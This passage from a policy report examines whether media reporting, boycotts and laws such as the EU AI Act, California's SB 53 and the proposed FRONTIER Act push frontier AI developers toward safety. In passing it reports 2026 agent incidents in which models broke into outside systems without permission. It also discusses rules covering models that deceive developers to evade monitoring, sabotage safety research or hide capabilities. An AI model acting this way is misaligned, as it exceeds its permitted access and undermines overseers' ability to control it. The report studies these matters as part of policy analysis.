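In most of the paper's simulations, reliable outlets are right nine times out of ten (q = 0.9) and adoption is worth 0.4 to the developer, so the left side is 0.32 × s. If safety costs 0.1, more than 31 per cent of users must follow reliable outlets before safety benefits the developer. If it costs 0.2, the threshold rises to 62.5 per cent. If it costs more than 0.32, safety never benefits the developer, even if every user follows reliable outlets.

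The units are arbitrary, so only the cost of safety relative to the gain from adoption matters. This may be why OpenAI reacted so differently to the two exposures. It gave up almost nothing by removing a clause that it said it had never used, whereas months of extra testing would have delayed a release while rivals were launching their own models. Google also gave up little when it repaired its search feature, as did Meta when it restricted minors' accounts after the Wall Street Journal had tested its chatbots. A handful of well-known cases can't prove the rule, though, particularly as the conduct that was easiest to stop was also the hardest to defend.

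The formula also assumes that reporters err equally in both directions, wrongly clearing one unsafe developer in ten and wrongly accusing one safe developer in ten. Real reporters probably miss unsafe developers far more often than they wrongly accuse safe ones. If d is the chance that they expose an unsafe developer and f the chance that they wrongly accuse a safe one, the condition becomes (d − f) × b × s > c. Suppose reporters never accuse a safe developer but expose only 30 per cent of unsafe ones. With b at 0.4 and c at 0.1, 83 per cent of users would then have to follow the reporters. With c at 0.2, the condition would fail even if every user did.

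### Why success makes users stop checking

Reliable reporting is worth getting only when users face a substantial mix of safe and unsafe products. In one of the paper's settings, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and gives up 0.05 to get reliable news. With these payoffs, following the news is the best choice when between about 30 and 88 per cent of developers are safe. Users do better to refuse every product below that range and to adopt every product above it, where following the news rarely helps them avoid an unsafe product and sometimes leads them to reject a safe one.

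This produces a cycle:

1. Many users follow reliable outlets, so unsafe developers lose customers and safe development spreads.
2. Once nearly every product is safe, users stop paying for news and adopt whatever is on offer.
3. Developers notice that safety no longer earns them anything, and unsafe products return.
4. Users get hurt and go back to reliable outlets.

A world in which every developer is safe and every user trusts them would therefore be stable only if safe products were cheaper to make than unsafe ones.

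The population can also collapse for good, with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues show that a small difference in the starting mixture can determine whether this happens. In two runs with identical costs, a population in which half of the developers started out safe kept cycling, while one that started with 45 per cent collapsed. The researchers then ran the model from 1,172,286 different starting states, and 38.6 per cent of them ended in collapse. That percentage gives every starting mixture equal weight, and nobody knows which mixture resembles the real market, so it is not a forecast.

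The average cooperation rate across all these runs was 0.54. This rate is the average of the share of developers who make safe products and the share of users who adopt, so a market in which everyone adopts and every product is unsafe would still score 0.5.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also simulated small populations of 100 users and 50 developers, in which individuals occasionally tried a new strategy at random. These populations did escape collapse, because there were always a few users who tried reliable outlets again and a few developers who tried being safe. The real market has only a handful of frontier developers, so one company's decisions can outweigh any general tendency to copy what works.

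The cycle reappears in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers. It models trust as a decision to check less often. Users deal with the same developer repeatedly, each check has a cost, and developers pay a fixed penalty for unsafe products. In one run, the penalty was a fifth of the cost of safety. While checking cost little, developers still quickly became safe, because users who had been let down stayed wary. When checking became more expensive, users checked less once things were going well, and safety rose and fell in waves. The paper's general conclusion is stricter. Widely used, safe products last only if penalties exceed the cost of safety and checking costs little enough for users to do it occasionally.

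Checking frontier models takes a lot of work. Ordinary users can notice when a model gives them a bad recipe, but they can't find out whether its developer rushed the tests for dangerous biological knowledge. Someone has to investigate on their behalf and keep watching through years in which nothing goes wrong.

### Harm to people who never chose the product

In the media-only model, an unsafe product hurts the person who adopts it. Its creators acknowledge this limit and say that accounting for wider harm to society would require a substantially different model. The limit matters most for the harms that frontier developers consider gravest. When criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the only users involved are the criminals, who got the help they wanted.

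If one payoff changes so that an unsafe product serves its user just as well as a safe one, and all the harm falls on other people, a self-interested user has no reason to follow reliable outlets, which cost money and sometimes advise against a useful product. The share s and the left side of the inequality then both fall to zero. Even perfect reporting would not help, because readers would have no selfish reason to act on it.

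Harm to outsiders is already common at a smaller scale. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. Members of the public suffered harm in 39 per cent of the cases and users in 35 per cent, with some overlap. The study counts people as "the public" if they were doing something they could not reasonably avoid, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. Because the database depends on what journalists found newsworthy, these percentages describe the collection, not AI harm in general. The agent incidents of 2026 also harmed outsiders, since the models broke into the systems of organisations that had not asked them to do anything.

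People sometimes boycott companies for the sake of others, over child labour or pollution that will never affect them. For catastrophic risks, the pressure users can exert depends on how many of them would give up a useful product to protect strangers.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the weekend when OpenAI agreed to supply the Department of Defense. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in one day, on Saturday 28 February, compared with an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous 30 days. From then until 3 March, uninstalls were three times their earlier level. The News International's *ChatGPT or ‘QuitGPT’?* (2026) adds that downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 per cent that Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday. Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free iPhone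 app in the United States and six other countries.

These changes are steep, but the percentages do not show how many people left. QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, claimed more than 2.5 million participants. KTVU reported that this total included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or had shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, they would have been about 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

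In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto (2026) considered a much larger exodus, in which 10 million people left and 5 per cent of them had been paying $20 a month. OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, which he put at 0.33 per cent of its 2026 revenue target of about $30 billion. Over a full year, the loss would be $120 million, or 0.4 per cent of the target. He may have underestimated the share who were paying, since people who feel strongly enough to quit may also have been more likely to subscribe. But even if all 2.5 million participants had been paying $20 a month, their departure would have cost OpenAI only about 2 per cent of the target.

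As a rough estimate from the media-only model, if 0.3 per cent of users change their behaviour because of what they read, and reporting is right nine times out of ten, bad publicity makes safeguards worthwhile for a developer only when they cost less than about 0.2 per cent of what adoption earns. A graver scandal might drive more people away, but if safety costs a quarter of the gain from adoption, 31 per cent of users would have to leave, roughly a hundred times as many.

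The boycott began in late January, before the military contract, over issues other than the safety problems that this kind of reporting uncovers. Attack of the Fanboy, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, traces its momentum to donations of $12.5 million each by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a political group that supports Trump. The campaign also objected to US immigration authorities using a tool powered by OpenAI's technology to screen job applicants. Some people who quit had several reasons. One software developer in Singapore was already annoyed by ChatGPT's coding and rambling answers when he learned about the donations. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, thought that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company but that a large one could put it under pressure.

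No published measurement appears to link a fall in AI use or sales to reporting on a developer's safety conduct. Longer trends in market share can't settle the question because they don't show why people switch. In June 2026, Hale reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini, although ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users. Some of those who moved may have been unhappy with OpenAI's conduct, but Nordqvist connects switching with the arrival of new models.

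Safety reporting may also prompt fewer users to leave than the military contract did. Alberto quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, who argued in the Guardian that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. In February 2026 users had an obvious alternative, because Anthropic had just refused the terms that OpenAI accepted. By September, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all entered outside systems without permission. Anyone who left one of these companies in protest would have had trouble finding a leading rival whose models had not done the same.

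### What followed a thousand AI incidents

Publicity can also change a developer's conduct even when the developer loses no users. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded the responses to 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, another public collection of AI failures and controversies. They defined ten kinds of response and used a language model to sort the cases. The model's labels matched those of human coders 87 per cent of the time for the kind of response and 79 per cent for who had responded, so the counts are approximate.

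| Response | Share of incidents | Who acted most often |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% | AI companies |
| Investigation | 34% | Regulators and other public bodies |
| Lawsuit | 17% | Affected users |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% | AI companies |
| Fine, charge or other punishment | 11% | Regulators and other public bodies |
| Change to the system's design | 11% | AI companies |
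| Public outcry | 9% | General public |
| Change of law or policy | 7% | Regulators and other public bodies |
| Compensation | 6% | AI companies |
| Permanent end of a product or feature | 4% | AI companies |

Companies usually responded with words and much less often changed anything. Regulators and other public bodies investigated 220 incidents, news organisations 77 and AI companies 72. Public bodies also imposed nearly all the punishments. Xiao and colleagues conclude that investigative journalism rarely brings accountability by itself. After ProPublica criticised an analytics system that the consultancy McKinsey had supplied to the Rikers Island jail in New York, the jail kept using it. The journalist Ko Narin had more effect when she exposed faked sexual images (deepfakes) of pupils in South Korean schools. Her reporting led to a public outcry and then a government investigation, and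 South Korea banned possession of such images.

The study understates the influence of the press in one respect. Most entries in AIAAIC come from news reports, so journalists had helped to publicise even the cases that regulators went on to investigate. For the same reason, the collection can't show how companies behave when nobody reports on them, so it is impossible to tell how many of the design changes they would have made anyway. The incidents also range from car crashes to recruitment software, and few involve frontier developers' decisions about testing and release.

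Richards and colleagues found even fewer responses from companies. Editors of the AI Incident Database had marked 163 news reports, covering 48 incidents, as containing an official response. But 97 per cent of these reports did not meet the database's own definition, which requires a developer or operator to acknowledge the incident directly and on its own initiative. Many contained only a quotation obtained by a journalist, often one blaming a supplier or the user. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from their different definitions, since Xiao and colleagues counted any public statement, including a denial.

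Richards and colleagues found no tendency for companies to respond more readily when they were publicly known to be responsible. A single known organisation had both built and operated the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a response. The victim's status seemed to matter more. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post and promised to improve. It opened a formal inquiry within a month when it had harmed another organisation. The researchers call this evidence tentative, which is fair given how few responses there were to compare.

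### Newspapers and misconduct in other industries

A better test would remove reporters from some companies but not others, then compare how the two groups behave. The decline of American local newspapers has produced something close to this experiment. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) studied factories, shops and other sites of publicly listed companies after a nearby newspaper closed. Over the next three years, recorded violations rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent.

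The data cover 26,450 violations at 10,647 sites between 2000 and 2017, including pollution, unsafe workplaces and fraud. Newspapers closed in different places and years from 2003 to 2015. For each closure, the researchers compared the change at sites in the affected area with the change over the same period at sites elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

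A failing local economy could both close a newspaper and tempt companies to cut corners, so Heese and colleagues tested whether this explained the rise in misconduct. The rise occurred mainly at sites of large or heavily covered companies, although less prominent companies in the same county faced the same economy. It also occurred mainly in counties that had only one newspaper before the closure. Misconduct rose, too, after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took away newspapers' income from classified advertisements but had no obvious effect on how factories behaved.

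The study can include only violations that an agency detected. If newspapers had also been helping agencies find misconduct, some violations would have gone undetected after the newspapers closed, and the true increase would be larger than the measured one.

Earlier research was mixed on whether critical press coverage changes what companies do. In Russia, critical coverage in British and American newspapers led companies to improve how they were run, partly because it put pressure on Russian regulators. In the United States, critical coverage of executives' pay did not reduce it. The evidence on public officials is also mixed. Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis that found no meaningful link between the amount of investigative reporting and the rate of corruption cases. After a newspaper closed, however, prosecutors more often settled such cases through plea deals instead of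 taking them to trial.

Frontier developers resemble the companies that newspapers affected most, because they are large and constantly in the news. But dozens of outlets cover them, so gaining or losing one would probably matter little. Local reporters also can't learn about an AI laboratory from its neighbours, who notice nothing, as they can about a factory from people who smell the chemicals or know an injured worker.

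A more basic difference between the newspaper study and the media-only model is that every violation in the study's data broke a federal rule and led to a penalty from one of 44 agencies. Heese said in an interview quoted by Talking Biz News that if the local media make no fuss, a company "can pay the penalty to regulators without it affecting your reputation". In his account, the press adds damage to the company's reputation to an existing punishment. The study therefore supports the claim that reporters make the law more effective, but it doesn't show how much they could achieve against conduct that no law forbids.

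## What the law lets regulators demand, forbid and punish

Unlike the companies in the newspaper study, frontier developers face few rules that an agency can enforce, and most of those rules took effect after mid-2025.

A law can give officials the power to require disclosure from a developer, inspect its models and records, stop a release, and punish a breach. Legislatures can grant any of these powers without the others. American states have mostly chosen disclosure backed by modest fines, whereas the European Union has granted some version of all four.

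### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever they are based. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, and what the tests found. Most of this goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and only when the office asks. The public gets a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

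Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request information from a developer. If the answers don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also demand access to the source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

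The Commission "may request" these steps under Article 93, but it can fine a developer under Article 101 for ignoring such a request, refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

A developer does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so the Commission will usually be acting on a model that people already use. A recall would do little once the model's weights were public.

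The act also does little about internal use. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble adds an exception for models that a company uses purely for internal processes. Once a model is on sale, the developer's risk assessment must also cover dangers that arise from its development. But a model that breaks into a website during training can stay outside the act altogether if it never goes on sale.

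### California's SB 53

California's law sets a higher threshold for computing power but gives more weight to internal use. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments that includes the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could contribute, in a way the law specifies, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The specified ways include helping someone make a biological weapon and escaping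 the developer's control.

The threshold is a fixed amount of computing power used in training, so a developer can no longer skip the report by declaring that a model isn't at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Models trained with less computing power still don't need a report. The developer may publish the report on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

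The framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot read these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal use public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A different draft, analysed by a California Assembly committee, would have required audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

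California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent incidents of 2026 caused no known deaths or injuries, so most of them probably did not have to be reported. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach about four weeks after discovering it, nearly twice California's limit, but it probably did not have to report the breach to California.

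SB 53 gives officials no right to test a model and no power to stop a release. Its only sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The attorney general can sue if a developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework.

Because a developer can be penalized for breaking its framework, the voluntary promises in it become legal duties. But the developer may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that had promised in its framework to pause, as Anthropic once did in its own policy, could therefore lawfully withdraw the promise by publishing the change and explaining why.

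### New York, Illinois and the Federal Trade Commission

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers much the same large developers as California's law. It includes most of California's requirements for frameworks, including those on internal use, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, but it cannot block a release.

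Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual audits of frontier models by independent third parties, beginning in 2028. Private auditors rather than officials will carry out these inspections, and only once a year, while developers release models every few months.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much older and broader law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It forbids deceptive business practices in almost every industry and has no threshold for computing power or revenue. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer that advertised a safety test it had never run could break the law even if no one was hurt. The law would apply to a developer's internal use of its models only if the developer misled customers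 about that use.

The FTC can demand documents and testimony before it brings a case, which is more than SB 53 lets California do. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It has to obtain an order against the conduct, and the company faces penalties of just over $50,000 each time it violates that order. The law against deception has little effect on a developer that promises nothing, and a company worried about the FTC can make its claims vaguer rather than make its tests match them.

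### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would give the federal government what every state law lacks, a power to halt a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

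- Any developer whose model used more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it followed the framework. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years. This catches companies that spend heavily before they earn much, which California's revenue test can miss.
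- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, must also hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. This organisation reports to the department at least every six months, and its reviews cover internal use.

The auditor would check whether a company kept its own rules, so a company with lax rules could pass easily. Judging whether the rules and safeguards are good enough would fall to the verification organisation. But the bill's standard for that judgement is loose, because it requires only that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected enormous benefits could use them to justify a considerable chance of disaster.

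The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody got hurt, so the bill would probably have covered more of the agent incidents of 2026. But it does not define "loss of control", so a developer could deny that it had happened, much as Google denied that Gemini's intrusions were misalignment.

The power to halt a model works through emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce:

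1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is the same as California's.
2. He issues a provisional order, which can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. He can skip advance notice if the danger is too close.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. He has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
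4. He can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if a new finding justifies it. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

This emergency power wouldn't cover most unsafe conduct, such as a rushed test or a missing system card. The definition covers cyberattacks by unsupervised agents, like the one on Hugging Face, but to issue an order the Secretary would also have had to foresee mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The bill would also limit the government. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the orders as the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.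 That would stop a president from improvising a ban, but it would also leave him with no other tool if the procedure proved too slow.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gave the bill a mixed review. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that other lawmakers in both chambers proposed intervening earlier, with mandatory testing before deployment.

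The bill is still a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, promised that the full text would follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so she will probably have to reintroduce the bill. Most of its duties would start no earlier than a year after enactment.

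### When a penalty deters

A fine deters a company that weighs costs against benefits only if

p × F > g,

where p is the chance that the company will have to pay, F is the size of the fine, and g is what the company gains from the breach. A small fine can work if it is nearly certain, and an unlikely one can work if it is huge.

The table shows how long an illustrative developer would need to take in revenue equal to each maximum penalty. The developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion, or about $38,000 a minute.

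| Law | Can officials stop a release? | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, usually after it has begun | 3% of turnover ($600 million) | 11 days |
| California's SB 53 | No | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | $3 million for a repeat violation | 79 minutes |
| FTC Act, deception | Only through an order against deceptive conduct | About $50,000 per violation of an order | Under 2 minutes |
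| FRONTIER Act (bill), reporting and audits | No | $1 million per violation per day | 26 minutes for each day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | Yes | $10 million per violation per day | About 4½ hours for each day |

Suppose a new model would add 5 per cent, or $1 billion a year, to the developer's turnover. The developer's safety framework promises a slow test. Skipping the test would bring the launch forward by two weeks and add about $38 million in sales.

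A single penalty under SB 53 cannot deter this breach, because a developer certain to pay the full $1 million would still come out $37 million ahead. To cancel the gain, the attorney general would have to prove 39 separate violations and win the maximum for each. Unlike the federal bill, SB 53 does not make each day a new violation. Even under the federal bill, the penalty for a two-week breach would be at most $14 million.

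A $600 million fine under the AI Act would deter the same gain if the developer thought the chance of paying it was above 6.4 per cent. But 3 per cent is the maximum, and a first offender could expect less. If the developer expected a fine of $60 million, the chance would have to exceed 64 per cent.

The example uses sales, not profit. Running a model is expensive, so the true gain from two weeks would be smaller. But customers who arrive early may stay, and beating a rival to market may help a company raise money. Even if the gain were only a tenth of the estimate, it would be nearly four times California's maximum.

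### What fines leave out

An order can cost a frontier developer much more than a fine. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended the model in the example for 90 days, the developer would lose about $247 million in sales. Executives also face the threat of prison, which the company cannot take on for them.

Litigation is also expensive, even for a company that wins, because lawyers search through years of email and executives spend days preparing testimony. SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place, so people injured by a model can still sue for damages, which are not capped at $1 million. They would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused their injury, which is hard when a criminal has used the model or when the evidence is inside the company.

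Small fines can also matter to a company that wants to be known for obeying the law. If a court found that the company had lied about catastrophic risk, the finding could worry business and government customers far more than the fine would. The formula still holds if F includes any resulting loss of business, but nobody can calculate that loss in advance, and it depends on people other than the regulator.

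### Is disclosure enough?

California requires developers to disclose information but doesn't set how safe a model must be, and there are good reasons for this. Nobody yet knows which tests reliably show that a model is dangerous, and Anthropic found its own thresholds ambiguous after applying them for more than two years. A legislature that wrote today's tests into law could force developers to keep running them after they stopped being useful. Disclosure also costs little compared with training a frontier model, and it doesn't require a state to employ experts who can overrule the developers' own.

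Mandatory reporting can also lead to stricter rules. According to the findings in SB 53, major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but their reporting was inconsistent. Standard reports let outsiders compare companies and notice when one falls behind. From January 2027, California must publish anonymised information about incidents each year, and its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions.

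The weakness of SB 53 is that it does not stop an honest developer from doing something dangerous. Suppose a company reports truthfully that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that its framework permits release anyway. The company would have complied with the law, and California could not stop the release.

Penalties for breaking a framework also give companies a reason to write weaker ones. Promising to run a particular test for six weeks is risky because the promise is easy to enforce, so a company may instead promise to test "as appropriate," which is almost impossible to violate. SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must cover but leaves the standards to the developer. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having the Department of Commerce write rules on what a framework must contain.

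Finally, most of what developers disclose is their own summary of their own tests, and SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets and information that bears on security. Developers must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years, but no outsider routinely checks whether the summaries are fair. Audits would help, and Illinois and the sponsors of the federal bill have both turned to them. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to go further and let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

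These arguments conflict less than they appear to. Uncertainty about which tests work is a reason not to prescribe tests in detail, but a much weaker reason to deny the state any power to act when a test reveals something alarming.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law displaces, or preempts, any state law that conflicts with it. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law preempting the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, though several people had tried to get one passed.

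Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts federal attempts to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, light national standard.

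On 1 July, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Courts have not settled the question. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a milder one before any court ruled.

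Federal pressure can weaken state law without preempting it. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, was "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

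Congress is now debating how far to override state laws, rather than whether to do so. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act proposed a three-year freeze on state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act itself, a July bill, has no time limit but is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The laws of California, New York and Illinois already cover these areas, and the word "new" leaves it unclear whether duties already in force would survive.

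Trahan's revision would replace this with a federal floor, under which states could keep laws that protect people better than federal law does. Comparing the laws could be difficult. If a state allowed 15 days to report an incident but defined incidents more broadly than Congress did, a court would have to decide whether the state's law was stronger or weaker.

The two sides met at a panel on 1 December. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued that differing state rules burden small businesses most. That is true of many AI laws, but it is a poor objection to SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Alan Butler of EPIC said that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of removing them. Fiefia objected to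 a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as fraud and children's safety with the states.

Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes a floor more likely. But they will hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and they would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

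## What has happened when regulators tried to enforce

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August. As of early December, neither law appears to have led to a fine against a frontier developer.

Headlines are a poor guide to how far a case has gone, because reporters use "probe" and "investigation" for anything from a letter to a lawsuit. An enforcement case can go through four stages:

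1. Question. An authority asks a company for information, either informally or through a binding request.
2. Investigation. The authority formally examines whether the company broke a particular law.
3. Finding. The authority or a court concludes that it did.
4. Sanction. The authority or a court imposes a fine, an order or a restriction.

An accusation by a campaign group or a rival comes before all of these and doesn't oblige an authority to act. Many cases rightly end early because the company answers satisfactorily or the evidence is weak.

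### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, one of the watchdog groups behind *The OpenAI Files*, claimed the release had broken SB 53. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

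SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so the dispute is about what OpenAI had promised. For models with High cyber risk, the framework calls for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

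OpenAI replied that it had not needed them. It said the clause applies only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

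Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. He thought OpenAI should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

The objection about timing has legal force because SB 53 would have let OpenAI add a condition about autonomy to its framework, as long as it published and justified the change. Instead, OpenAI stated the condition in a safety report on a single model. Only a court could decide whether the framework already contained that condition. If it did, OpenAI had nothing to amend. If it didn't, a sentence in a safety report may not count as an amendment, in which case OpenAI released the model in breach of its own rules.

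Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the company would still have to be right that the model fell below its threshold for long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A high rank shows only that a model did better than its competitors, so neither the benchmarks nor the proxy tests can prove whether the newer model crossed OpenAI's threshold. This uncertainty helps OpenAI, because the attorney general would normally have to prove a violation to win.

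California's attorney general had taken no public action when Nolan's article appeared on 10 February. His office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The publicly known case is therefore only an accusation, though the office may have opened an investigation privately.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires little more of a company than following a safety plan it chose itself. The dispute suggests that even this requirement is hard to enforce when the company wrote the disputed clause and runs the test that determines whether the clause applies. With penalties capped at $1 million per violation, a state lawyer might well prefer to wait for a clearer case.

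Still, because of the law, OpenAI had to defend its conduct as lawful in 2026, and in doing so it told the public how it interprets its own rules. A year earlier, the same complaint would have been about a broken promise, and OpenAI could have ignored it at little risk.

### Brussels and the agent incidents

Until August 2026, the Commission depended largely on developers' cooperation. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

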